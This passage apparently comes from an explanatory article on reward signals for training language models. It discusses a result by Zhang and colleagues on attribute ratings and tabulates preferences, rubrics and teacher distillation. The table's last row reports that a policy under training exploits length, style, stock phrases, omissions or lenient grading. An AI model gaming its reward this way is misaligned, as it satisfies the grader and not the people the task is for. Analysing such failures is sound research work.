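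Using the single score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute ratings, so the attributes seem to have helped mainly by shaping what the shared model learned. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a response's average attribute rating is at least c × (its single score) − ε for some constants c and ε. The guarantee is useful only if ε is small and c isn't close to zero, which the theorem does not ensure. The gold model was a preference reward model, so these results don't show that people would prefer the chosen responses.

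### The three signals side by side

The table describes each signal in its common form, with a reward model for preferences, a weighted sum for rubrics and sampled-token distillation for the teacher.

| | Preferences | Rubric | Teacher's token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cost | Many choices in advance, after which scoring is cheap | Criteria for each prompt and grading for each rollout | No labels, but a trained teacher that exposes its probabilities |
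| Density | At most one bit per pair, which becomes one number per response | One verdict per criterion, which becomes one number per response | One number per token |
| Auditability | Low, because the score comes without reasons | High, because people can read the criteria and check the verdicts | Low, because scores show where the models disagree but not why |
| Coverage | Whatever raters notice, on responses like those they compared | Only what the criteria mention | Whatever the teacher does, good or bad, on text it can continue sensibly |
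| Typical failure | The policy exploits length, style or stock phrases | The policy exploits omissions and lenient grading | The student learns little from an incompatible teacher, or inherits its faults |
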